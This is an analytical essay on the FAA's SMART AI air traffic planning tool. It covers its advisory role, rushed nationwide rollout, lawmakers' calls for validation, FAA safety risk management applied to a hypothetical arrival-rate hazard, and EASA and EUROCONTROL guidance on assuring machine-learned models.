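Suppose storms are building across the usual route of an evening flight from Chicago to LaGuardia. FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and decide whether to recommend another route. If they do, they send the recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, and local managers there decide whether to act on it, according to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026). The reroute then goes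 to the airline, which can also turn it down, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) explains. At the airline, a dispatcher would handle it. If everyone agrees, the flight takes the new route, and the controllers along it separate the aircraft from others as usual.

This gives SMART low authority at every stage. Unlike Europe's CASA, SMART can do very little without a person's decision.

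There is also some evidence that managers can refuse recommendations in practice. Delta told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted reroutes around weather on 4 November, and that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. Managers therefore don't approve everything, but the figures don't show whether the eight routes they rejected were worse than the 50 they accepted.

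Some reports say that controllers accept or reject the advice. At the launch, however, the FAA said that "local leadership" would make that choice, according to a statement quoted by MeriTalk. This is probably the better arrangement, since a controller busy with traffic has little time to assess a proposed route. But it means that the person who approves a reroute is not the person who has to fit the aircraft in.

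One of SMART's selling points is that the FAA and the airlines share a single picture of schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions. This should prevent the confusion that arises when each side plans from its own forecast, but it could also make the reviews less independent. If the specialist in Washington, the local manager and the dispatcher all look at the same wrong forecast, their three approvals may provide little more protection than one.

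### What "separate from control" means

Officials rely heavily on the argument that SMART is separate from air traffic control, and they use "separate" in two senses. The first concerns equipment. Bedford testified that the software operates separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. If SMART stopped working, controllers should still have their radar displays, radios and alarms.

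The other reason is that SMART's job is limited. It issues no turns, speeds or altitudes, and the FAA says it cannot take over an aircraft or replace a controller. Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years as an FAA controller, told WBOI that he doesn't fear the tool going rogue, because people will still keep aircraft safely apart. His view is useful here because he is otherwise lukewarm about SMART, which he calls "another tool in the toolbox".

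Both claims are plausible, but Bedford's claim about equipment needs more detail than he has given publicly. SMART takes in flight paths and staffing figures, so it must receive data that originate in FAA systems. A one-way link out of those systems would be much easier to defend than a two-way link.

The national ground stop of 13 November, three days after the FAA extended SMART to the whole country, shows why such details matter. Bedford attributed it to a contractor's technician installing a router in Arkansas, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The network became unstable, and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines. In his account, which does not involve SMART, one faulty installation halted departures nationwide.

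A supporter of the trial could also find some reassurance in the events of 13 November. The FAA was unsure whether the network was safe, so it stopped departures for at least four hours, which delayed passengers. It could do the same if a plan went badly wrong. However, stopping departures works best when the fault is obvious, as it was that day, when staff knew the network was overloaded. A plan for 36 landings on an evening when the runway can take 28 may look normal until the aircraft are on their way.

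Neither kind of separation stops SMART from affecting the traffic, since its purpose is to change which aircraft reach a sector and when. If it can reduce controllers' workload this way, its mistakes can also increase that workload, so supporters can't claim the benefit and also claim that mistakes have no effect on control.

The more defensible claim is that the effect is limited. Controllers can slow aircraft or put them in holding patterns, a facility can refuse a recommendation, and the Command Center can stop departures. Poor forecasts also put controllers in this position without SMART. Bedford told the subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing nineteen flights bound for Reagan National to divert.

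The best part of the case for a trial is the comparison with the existing planning process. The new planner's error rate is unknown, but the existing process also makes errors, some of them large. Bedford said that SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm. He may be right, and the FAA could test the claim by running SMART on that day's data and publishing the resulting forecast.

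### Reroutes now, schedules later

SMART has so far done much less than officials have said it will do. Bedford said on launch day that the FAA was starting with "subtle trajectory changes" and weather advice to the Command Center. The larger plan is to coordinate airline schedules before aircraft depart.

| Use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rerouting flights around weather or traffic | In use since September; all of the FAA's published savings come from it |
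| Advising the Command Center on weather | In use since September, according to Bedford |
| Rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather | Described in October as an initial use; not part of the published savings |
| Coordinating schedules and routes before departure | Planned |
| Working out the best order of arrivals | Part of the stated design; absent from the results officials have described |

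When the FAA announced the nationwide extension on 10 November, it credited SMART with a part in 180 reroutes. On average, each had shortened the flight by 10 minutes and cut its fuel use by almost 80 gallons. Together they saved about 30 hours of flying and a little over 14,000 gallons in 50 days, with between three and four flights rerouted a day. Pope says all 180 flights were in the Washington area. Later in November, the FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that more than 200 flights had been rerouted nationally, with about the same average savings, and that one reroute in Atlanta had saved an hour.

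These benefits are modest and believable, but each saving depends on an estimate for a route the flight didn't take, and neither Pope nor the Atlanta newspaper explains how the FAA made that estimate. The figures measure efficiency, and 180 flights are far too few to show anything about rare accidents.

Guy also explained that some of the benefit comes from flights that the older system would often rule out but that better weather information shows to be possible. If the forecast is right, SMART can save time by sending aircraft through airspace that planners would previously have avoided. If it is wrong, flights head towards the storm, and crews and controllers have to find another route while the aircraft are in the air. People can still refuse the advice, but SMART may use up the margin that the older system's caution provided.

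Schedule coordination would be a bigger change. At a Senate hearing earlier in 2026, Bedford said that the FAA needed to manage traffic "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want". On 20 October he said that SMART was not meant to "nationalise" airline schedules and would give each airline recommendations on its own schedule, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). The two statements are compatible if airlines remain free to ignore the recommendations. But an airline that moves a flight to a less popular time loses passengers to any rival that does not move its own, so voluntary advice may not change much. If the FAA later penalised airlines for refusing, SMART would gain authority without any change to its software.

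Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reproduces a report by Ars Technica, lists determining the best order of arrivals among SMART's intended functions. That might mean the landing order at a runway, which an arrival manager such as TBFM handles, or only a rough order in which flights should reach a busy area. Officials have given examples of reroutes and weather advice, including a shorter and faster route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth. There is no public sign yet that SMART sequences landings anywhere. If it began to, its output would take effect much sooner, and reviewers would have less time to reject it.

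### Whether waiting has a safety cost

The FAA is short thousands of certified controllers, and many of those it employs work mandatory overtime. Bedford told the House subcommittee that a flight from Atlanta to New York takes almost 40 minutes longer than it did 20 years ago because "the 'road' is clogged". If SMART spreads the traffic out, controllers should face fewer peaks, when they have the least attention to spare.

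In April, Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, said that "humans will separate airplanes" but that the country had lacked a system for managing its airspace before the day begins, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. His remarks support the idea of better planning more than the FAA's SMART tool itself, since the union says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing it.

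Duffy and Bedford both say that SMART will lighten controllers' load, but the published results don't include workload, and minutes saved are a poor measure of it. If a storm closes the usual route and SMART sends ten flights through a neighbouring sector, each flight might save 10 minutes compared with waiting, but that sector's controller gets ten extra aircraft. Staffing data could help SMART avoid a sector that is short of people, but checking whether it does would require measurements in the sectors themselves, such as peak aircraft counts, minutes of holding and controllers' own workload ratings.

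FedScoop reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. If so, waiting to try it mostly wastes passengers' time and airlines' fuel. Those losses matter, but they are a weaker reason to hurry than overworked controllers would be.

### The rollout

In June Steve Fulton, an FAA certification adviser, said that the first deployment would cover en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. That would have been a cautious start, because aircraft at that height are mostly cruising, well away from the crowded airspace around airports. The FAA would then expand as it validated the process, according to Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. Even so, Fulton told Aviation Week that some of the airlines and other operators involved were telling the FAA "You're going too fast", a remark repeated in Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To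 Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*.

Limited operations began on 21 September, 13 weeks after the contract announcement. The FAA now described the starting area by naming Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Duffy promised to "slow roll" the tool and expected passengers to notice a gradual improvement by the following summer. In October the FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

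By then the FAA was 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's account of a letter from House Democrats. Bedford told the subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA had expanded SMART because airlines and others in the industry wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. That argument is reasonable, because a flight from Washington to Dallas crosses several centres' airspace, and a trial confined to one region can't show how well SMART plans a long route. But demand from users isn't evidence of good results, and a trial in six or seven centres could have answered the same question with less traffic at risk.

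Bedford also said that validation with airlines was continuing, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. This validation tests whether the advice is useful. That fits the rest of the FAA's case, which relies for safety on the reviewers and controllers around SMART rather than on its accuracy.

The FAA has said less about testing for safety. At the launch it promised to keep testing the platform, training employees and assessing how it was working. AVweb notes that the FAA's announcement of 10 November did not address lawmakers' questions about testing and training. When Reuters asked about the House Democrats' letter on 24 November, the FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to them directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

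Private explanation seems to have worked better, at least for a time. On 2 October, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. But Beyer then joined the lawmakers whose letter of 9 October asked for a pause.

At the December hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks. An officer inside the project can find problems early, but the protection this gives depends on whether the officer can halt the trial and what result would justify halting it. Bedford's reported answer addresses neither question. CBS News' *Problems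 at FAA run far deeper* covers Duffy's testimony to a Senate subcommittee the next day, including the ground stop and the FAA's oversight of its contractor, but doesn't mention SMART.

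## The case for independent validation before use

When Johnson asked Bedford for benchmarks, the answer described safeguards around SMART, including a safety officer in the project and separation from controllers' systems. Critics of the launch want the FAA to write down what could go wrong, what result would count as a pass and what staff should do if the tool fails. They want somebody outside the project to check all this before any advice reaches live traffic. House Democrats have pressed the point in three letters since October, mostly through questions.

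### What an advisory label leaves open

SMART is advisory, so its recommendations take effect only if a person agrees. But a flight that takes a recommended route reaches the same sector at the same minute as it would if a computer had ordered it there. By Delta's count, facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. A tool whose advice people follow that often shapes traffic nearly as much as one they have to obey.

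Supporters' reply that controllers can handle whatever traffic results is itself a safety claim, so it needs evidence too. The FAA could test it in a simulator before launch by measuring how many extra aircraft a particular sector can take in bad weather with one controller missing. Without such evidence, anyone who argues that bad advice causes only delay is assuming what a safety assessment is supposed to establish.

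The FAA's published results show why critics want the pass criteria set in advance. The FAA reported 180 reroutes in 50 days, with an average saving of 10 minutes, but it could also have called 90 reroutes and an average saving of 4 minutes a promising start. It has not published how many wrong forecasts or overloaded sectors would have stopped SMART from expanding beyond Washington.

Those results also suggest that waiting would have sacrificed little. If SMART had spent those 50 days in shadow operation, airlines would have missed out on about 30 hours of saved flying time, a tiny amount for the industry. Supporters can fairly argue that the benefits will grow as SMART expands, and that only live use shows whether airlines accept the advice. These arguments apply equally to a live trial that starts three months later with its criteria already in place.

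The demand for independence is less clear. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that Representative Don Beyer wants the FAA to show that SMART is safe through "air traffic controller feedback and independently verified testing". The request is reasonable because the FAA bought SMART, runs the air traffic service that uses it and regulates aviation safety, and its administrator led the project himself. A safety officer embedded in the project may be well placed to find faults but isn't independent of it. The critics haven't said whether another FAA office would be independent enough or whether the tester must come from outside the agency.

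### The three letters

| Letter | Main request | Public response by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, from more than two dozen House Democrats to Duffy and Bedford | Pause SMART, and answer questions on testing, training and oversight by 19 October | No published reply; the FAA extended SMART nationwide on 10 November |
| 13 October, from 23 House Democrats to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency | Audit SMART and FMDS; no deadline | No announced decision |
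| 24 November, from 24 House Democrats to Bedford | Supply validation data and explain the safeguards against outages by 30 November | No published reply; the FAA said it would answer the lawmakers directly |

The 9 October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), is the most detailed. Its most useful questions concern records the FAA should already have if it followed its usual procedures. The lawmakers ask whether anyone made a formal In-Service Decision, which is the FAA's approval to put a system into operation, and whether Department of Transportation leaders directed the launch date. They ask for the signed safety risk assessment and whether the FAA waived or shortened any review to meet the 21 September launch date. They also ask how accurate SMART is in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

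Another question is whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and where the FAA records any overrides. Without those records, nobody could tell later whether accepting a recommendation had caused problems for controllers.

The letter also cites M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum on federal use of AI. According to the letter, the memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside this category because it controls nothing. The lawmakers anticipated this argument and asked for the written determination if the department had reached that conclusion.

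Four days later, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to examine how the FAA assesses the risks of SMART and FMDS, how it plans to test and certify them, and whether it has measurable standards for safety and reliability, according to MeriTalk. They also asked why the FAA had started in the congested airspace around Washington rather than somewhere simpler. An audit would suit this dispute because auditors can read documents that the FAA doesn't want to publish. But it would probably take many months, while SMART stayed in use, and it would mainly judge the FAA's process rather than retest the forecasts.

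The audit request's warning that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" is less convincing. Hallucination usually refers to language models inventing facts. FedScoop describes SMART as predictive AI, so a wrong forecast that looks reliable seems more likely, but the FAA has published too little about the models to rule out either problem.

The November letter's signatories were angrier, saying they had received no "substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion, CNA reports. They also pointed to reports that FAA staff may have faced retaliation for raising safety concerns about the rapid rollout. The allegation is unproven but would be serious if true, because a trial that relies on staff to notice problems needs staff who are willing to report them.

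The lawmakers also mentioned the 13 November ground stop in their letter. According to AVweb, the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause and says the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This partly answers the lawmakers' question about outages, since a SMART failure would be less likely to spread to controllers' equipment. It doesn't address the concern about bad advice, because people pass that advice on to facilities.

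### Nationwide use on day 50

A 90-day period that began on 21 September would end on 20 December, but the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, day 50. The October letter's signatories expected the evaluation to come before any nationwide deployment. According to Broderick, the FAA itself had planned in June to expand SMART as it validated the process.

On 1 December, Bedford said the reason for expanding SMART nationwide was that airlines and others wanted to test it on more routes. By then SMART had been in use for 71 days, and he said that validation was still under way, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Expanding early could have been justified if the FAA had decided in September that a certain result by day 50 would be enough, and SMART had achieved it. The remaining 40 days might then have added little. The expansion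 also made the rest of the evaluation harder, because no en route centre remained outside the trial for comparison.

The complaint is therefore a fair criticism of how the FAA ran its trial, but it doesn't show that SMART's advice was bad or that the expansion put any aircraft at risk.

### The union, the airlines and Congress

Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, welcomed better advance planning in April. In September the union, which had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, said that it could not yet judge how the tool would affect controllers, according to the public radio network NPR. Supporting better planning does not commit the union to vouching for a tool that it hasn't examined.

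The FAA and Air Space Intelligence may have tested SMART thoroughly without NATCA, the controllers' union, and individual controllers may have helped. But the FAA can't cite the union's agreement as evidence, and its tests may have missed problems that working controllers would have spotted, such as a reroute that looks efficient but sends aircraft through a sector just as the shift changes.

The evidence about training is second-hand. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that Beyer said on launch day he had been told controllers were neither consulted on the design nor trained to use SMART. The October letter cites "several sources" for its claim that frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all. The local managers who decide whether to follow SMART would need training, even if the FAA could argue that controllers need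 little because they don't operate it. At the December hearing, Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, said that aviation labour groups were telling lawmakers "the opposite" of the FAA's assurances that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. MeriTalk's account of his remarks doesn't name the groups.

Airlines have worried more about pace and clarity. By June, some had told the FAA it was moving too fast. Days before the launch, they still couldn't find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The confusion eased in the final week, when officials described their plans more clearly, according to lines from the same report reposted in LampLighter's *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (2026).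 In its summary, Politico called the launch "more modest" than earlier plans.

The airlines have been publicly enthusiastic about SMART. Airlines for America, their main association, spoke of its potential to strengthen safety. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the tool would do more to reduce delays than anything in decades "if it works as we think it can". That condition is a good reason to test the tool, although neither he nor the association has joined the call for a pause.

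Everyone who signed the letters is a Democrat. Republicans on the committee joined them on 1 December in questioning Bedford about the ground stop, unspent modernisation money and a request for another $50 billion, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, but press accounts of the hearing don't report any Republican views on SMART. Bedford was the only witness listed in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)*, so members heard no testimony from the union, the developer or an independent tester.

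### One hazard under the FAA's own rules

Validation before use could follow an existing procedure. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic services, has a process called safety risk management for changes that could affect safety. Staff describe the change, identify its hazards, rate how severe and how likely their effects are, and set controls. A responsible official then accepts the remaining risk, and staff monitor the change in use.

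A hypothetical hazard shows what this would involve for SMART. Suppose the tool forecasts clear weather at LaGuardia and its forecast supports a rate of 36 landings an hour, but fog cuts the real rate to 28. The Command Center sends the rate of 36 to several facilities, which all release flights to match it. Officials haven't said that SMART proposes arrival rates, but it advises the Command Center on weather, which largely determines them.

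A poor description of the change can hide the hazard. For example, "a cloud-based tool that advises planners" suggests one person looking at one screen, but AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes a longer path, from specialists in Washington to the Command Center and then to managers at each facility. A useful description would also state how many facilities can receive the same forecast, how long before departure they get it, and which older forecast they would otherwise use.

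The next step is to state the hazard precisely enough to analyse, such as "several facilities release flights to an arrival rate that the runway cannot accept" rather than "SMART may be wrong". Analysts can then list possible causes, such as a stale weather feed, a runway closure that nobody entered, or a kind of fog missing from the training data. They also need to consider the worst realistic conditions for the hazard, perhaps a busy evening when the nearest alternative airports also have fog and the approach facility is short of staff.

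The FAA rates severity from minimal to catastrophic and likelihood from frequent to extremely improbable, then combines the two into a low, medium or high risk. In this example, 8 aircraft are waiting after an hour and 16 after two. If they all have plenty of fuel and room to hold, the effect is mostly delay. If some enter a sector already full of flights avoiding a storm, a controller might lose separation between two of them, and the worst outcome is a collision. The analysts should rate each credible outcome separately, because rating only the most common one would hide the risk of collision.

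Likelihood has to be built up from several estimates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- SMART overstates the rate this badly on 1 evening in 50;
- reviewers miss half of those errors;
- 1 in 200 of the resulting overloads leads to a loss of separation.

That gives one loss of separation in 20,000 evenings (50 × 2 × 200), or about 55 years at one airport. If 30 airports had the same exposure, one of them would have a loss of separation about every 22 months. A likelihood rating for a trial in one region therefore can't be applied to the whole country without adjustment.

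The calculation also shows which evidence is missing. Shadow operation could measure how often SMART overstates the rate. Planting errors in exercises could show how often reviewers miss them, and simulations with working controllers could help with the last figure. All three could begin before any flight followed SMART's advice, but the estimate for rare losses of separation would still be rough.

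Controls should break the chain at a particular point. One option is to compare SMART's rate with a rate from a separate weather forecast and use the lower figure whenever they differ by more than four landings. If that caught nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise get through, the interval across 30 airports would grow from 22 months to about 18 years. But if both forecasts used the same faulty weather feed, the comparison might catch almost none of them. Another control is a fallback with a fixed trigger. Once expected holding passes 20 minutes, the Command Center stops departures to LaGuardia and returns to a rate set without SMART. Staff would need to rehearse this, because flights already in the air will keep arriving after the stop.

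Then an official with authority over the affected service signs to accept the remaining risk. The FAA's rules don't allow a change to go ahead while its risk is still high. This hazard involves several facilities, so someone responsible for all of them should sign, because a manager at one centre can't accept a risk on behalf of another.

Monitoring checks whether the estimates were right. For this hazard, staff would compare planned and actual landings every evening, and record minutes of holding and the number of recommendations that facilities refused. They would also need to set a limit beyond which the change goes back for review. If SMART overstated the landing rate by eight or more on three of the first 50 evenings, the assumed frequency of one in 50 would look doubtful, and the FAA should reconsider before adding airports. Expanding from one region to 22 centres would itself be a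 reason to repeat the assessment, because it would change the description the analysts started from.

The FAA may have done all of this, or it may have done much less and still followed its rules, which allow a shorter record when staff find that a change introduces no new hazard. An official who believed that controllers could cope with any plan might reasonably reach that finding for SMART. The disagreement between the FAA and its critics would then be about whether a wrong plan counts as a hazard.

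### Which documents are public

The FAA and the Department of Transportation have published a fact sheet, press releases, the approximate value of the contract, and totals for reroutes, time and fuel. These sources explain what SMART is for and who may refuse its advice, but they contain no safety assessment.

The documents that would help most are not public:

- the safety risk assessment, with its list of hazards and the name of the official who accepted the risk;
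- the In-Service Decision, if anyone made one;
- test results for the models, including their accuracy in severe weather and with missing data;
- the criteria for the 90-day evaluation, and the results on which the FAA relied when it expanded SMART on day 50;
- the department's decision on whether SMART is high-impact AI, and any impact assessment that followed;
- the training given to specialists and local managers, and the procedure for overriding advice.

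Some of these may not exist, and the FAA may have good reason to withhold parts of others, such as the developer's trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The FAA could still say whether an official signed a safety risk assessment before 21 September, who signed it, and whether anyone revised it before 10 November.

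## The case for evidence about the learned model itself

Even if the FAA completed a full safety risk assessment for SMART before launch, its analysts would still have needed to know how often the tool's forecasts overstate a runway's capacity. If a trained model makes those forecasts, they could not learn this by inspecting the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working since 2018 on what developers should supply in such cases. EASA thinks a learned model needs its own evidence in addition to ordinary software assurance, and that the amount of evidence should grow with the risk and with how heavily people rely on the model.

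### What ordinary software assurance misses

Aviation usually assures software mainly by controlling how people write it. Engineers set out what the program must do, trace each requirement to lines of code, and test the result. This process has to be more rigorous when a failure could have worse effects. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for this process deliberately avoid giving software a failure probability. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware part will break, but a programming mistake is either present or absent, so the process is meant to find and correct mistakes.

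A trained model can pass through such a process and still forecast badly. Developers would train a model because nobody can write down LaGuardia's arrival rate for every mix of wind, cloud, runway and traffic. The code might carry out the model's arithmetic perfectly even though the patterns the model learned from 2019 data no longer hold in 2026. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, adds that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings, their data or the model itself.

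Pai shows how to give a trained model a failure probability all the same. Once training has ended, the model always gives the same output for the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong about any particular input. What varies is how often each input turns up:

chance of a wrong output = sum over all inputs x of p(x) × w(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

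Suppose a hypothetical arrival-rate model is badly wrong on 12% of foggy evenings and 1% of clear ones. If one evening in ten is foggy, it is badly wrong on 2.1% of all evenings (0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1%), or about 1 in 48. In a season with fog on three evenings in ten, the same model is badly wrong on 4.3%, or about 1 in 23. Its overall error rate means little unless the developer also states the conditions in which it was measured and how common they were.

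### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with their users. The planning examples below are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Planning example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | A model that sorts old delay records for an archive |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | A traffic forecast on a flow manager's screen; a proposed landing order that a controller can change |
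| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while people oversee it | A learned slot allocator that sends out take-off times while staff watch and can step in |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | The same allocator with nobody supervising it |

SMART, as the FAA describes it, would be Level 1. An arrival-order adviser whose output affects aircraft within the hour would also be Level 1, because the levels describe the system's role, not the time horizon or the possible harm. This is a reason to treat the level as only one input to the safety case.

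The level also depends on the system around the model. If CASA took its hourly rate from a learned forecast instead of from staff, the combination would look like Level 2, even though the model itself only made a forecast.

CASA does not use machine learning. It might count as AI under the broad definition in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), which includes search and optimisation methods. But the detailed guidance EASA published in 2024 applies only to machine learning, so it does not cover conventional schedulers.

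### Learning assurance for an arrival-rate model

That guidance is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It isn't law, and EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The MLEAP research project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024, looked for practical ways to meet the objectives for learning assurance. The project's slides, *MLEAP Stakeholders Day* (EASA, 2024), list many of those objectives. None of the slides' three aviation examples is a traffic planner, so what follows applies the objectives to an imaginary one, a model that forecasts LaGuardia's arrival rate for each quarter-hour of the next 12 hours.

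The developer starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the model is meant to work. For LaGuardia, these might include every runway configuration in regular use, wind up to a certain strength, all four weather categories, and forecasts no more than an hour old. The developer should also state how often each condition occurs, for the reason given in the fog example. A single domain may be too coarse. In one MLEAP example, a collision-avoidance system for drones, the developers divided the domain into parts to suit 45 separate models. An arrival-rate developer could treat each runway configuration separately, which would quickly show that some configurations have very little data.

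The weather inputs in the data must be the forecasts that staff would have had at the time, because a model trained on the actual weather would look far better in testing than in use. The developer must also define what counts as a true arrival rate, and might exclude evenings when a ground delay program reduced traffic.

The data should be representative, with conditions in the proportions that occur in use, and complete, with every part of the domain covered. These aims can conflict. A representative year at LaGuardia may contain few evenings of dense fog with one runway closed, and adding more for completeness makes the data less representative. In July 2024 the MLEAP partners reported that developers often addressed neither property and had few tools for checking them.

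The developer then separates the training data from the test data. Assigning quarter-hours at random could put 18:00 in the training data and 18:15, in the same bank of fog, in the test data, so the test would show little about how the model performs in new conditions. Splitting by whole days avoids this, and holding back the latest days also shows how well the model performs as conditions change over time. But a late block may cover only one season, as in Wang and colleagues' study, where the test period was just over three weeks in autumn. For a New York planner, the developer would need test days from every season and could not use them to choose between versions of the model.

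Performance targets should come from the safety assessment, but Pai points out that current guidance doesn't explain how. He demonstrates his method on an onboard system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. An earlier safety analysis had allowed missed signs to cause no more than 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Adjusting for the average number of signs and the length of a flight gave the learned component an allowance of 2 in 10,000. From that figure, Pai works out how many of twelve successive camera images the model can miss.

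The same reasoning applies to LaGuardia. In the previous section's invented hazard, reviewers missed half of the planner's serious errors, and 1 in 200 of the resulting overloads led to a loss of separation. If the FAA tolerates one such loss in 100,000 evenings, the model can overstate the rate by eight or more landings on at most 1 evening in 250 (100,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 200). This target is more useful than a low average error because it covers only errors in the dangerous direction.

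EASA also asks for a quantified guarantee of generalisation, which is a limit on how much worse the model will do on days it has never seen, and for a check of that limit against the test data. This check can catch overconfident forecasts, such as Wu and colleagues' for LaGuardia, before flow managers use them. A developer who had promised that those forecasts' 90% ranges were reliable would have failed it. Showing that a model meets the 1-in-250 target would be much harder. Even if every evening were an independent trial, the developer would need about 750 evenings, or two years, without a serious overstatement to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

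For robustness and stability, the developer should show that retraining on slightly different data gives a similar model, that small changes in input don't cause erratic changes in output, and that the model copes with adverse conditions such as a missing weather report. Some sharp changes in output are correct. LaGuardia's arrival rate can drop sharply when the cloud falls just low enough to end visual approaches, so a perfectly smooth forecast would be wrong. Tests for erratic output therefore have to distinguish real changes in the arrival rate from errors in the model.

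The model that goes into service is often a converted copy of the one the developer trained, running on different computers and software. The developer should therefore rerun the test cases on the deployed version and compare its outputs with the original's. This check should also measure speed, because a correct forecast is useless if it arrives after the departure times have gone out. Every later update needs a version number and a record of which tests it has passed.

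Flow managers and engineers need different explanations of a model's forecasts. A flow manager needs to see, for example, that a forecast of 28 landings is based on a 60% chance of fog, and whether the situation is outside the conditions in which the model was tested. Engineers need enough stored data to work out afterwards why the model made a particular forecast. EASA treats these as separate kinds of explainability and says the depth of explanation should suit the context, so a tool used to plan hours ahead might give more detail than one for a busy controller.

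The last step is to monitor the model in use. Staff compare its forecasts with what happened, look for inputs that have drifted from the training data, and set limits that trigger a review when exceeded. Overstated arrival rates are fairly easy to catch because they leave aircraft waiting. If the model understates the rate and staff follow it, the runway never reaches capacity and the error may go unnoticed.

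### Which steps a low-risk planner could relax

EASA's concept paper has a chapter on proportionality that adjusts the objectives to the risk, so not every system has to go through all of this with equal rigour. EASA's 2026 paper describes a further filter for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool needs its own qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related task without full and independent verification, but may not need it if somebody verifies the output that way.

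This test gives different results for an AI planner's scheduler and its forecaster. A short program can check a finished landing schedule against its constraints, so a learned scheduler might avoid much of the burden of providing evidence about the model itself. The forecast arrival rate can't be verified this way in advance. A flow manager who finds a forecast plausible has reviewed it but hasn't independently verified it.

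On these principles, the developer of a Level 1 arrival-rate model whose errors would have modest consequences could reasonably ask to relax the most demanding steps. Measured error on the test days could replace a mathematical bound on generalisation, sampled checks could replace formal proofs of stability, and the developer's own staff could do some of the verification otherwise left to independent reviewers. The regulator would have to agree to each concession. Dropping the stated domain, the data records, the untouched test set or the monitoring would make little sense, because without them nobody could tell what the remaining evidence applied to.

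### EUROCONTROL's draft case from 2021

*Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) is an early attempt at such a case for a real planning system. It presents a draft safety case for a learned model that EUROCONTROL was exploring for its network systems. EASA was then preparing its first guidance and intended to draw on the work. Climb and descent prediction later became one of two air traffic examples in the concept paper, alongside the time-based separation tool.

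The new model would only predict climb and descent rates, using data from past flights. EUROCONTROL's software forecasts how many flights will be in a sector by calculating each flight's path in three dimensions and time. A component called Curtain calculated these paths with rates from BADA, a fixed table of aircraft performance. Those rates can be wrong, partly because nobody knows an aircraft's take-off weight several hours ahead. The model would pass its predictions to Curtain, whose output supported flight planning, flow management and the allocation of transponder codes.

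Krastev's main claim was that these three services would continue to meet their specifications. He and five colleagues, including an expert who worked with both EASA and EUROCONTROL, examined how the model or Curtain could fail and traced each failure to its effect on the services. For flow management, the two effects were incorrect traffic forecasts and loss of the whole system. Every kind of service failure they found was already on EUROCONTROL's list for its existing software.

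The case then set 18 requirements. The most important were:

- Curtain must be able to calculate the path another way, for example from the BADA table, and must have rules for when to do so.
- Curtain must check each prediction against set criteria, and the model must report an error if it detects one itself.
- The developers must apply learning assurance and test the model on real flight plans before operation.
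- The model must handle up to 100 requests a second, with an alarm if predictions take too long.
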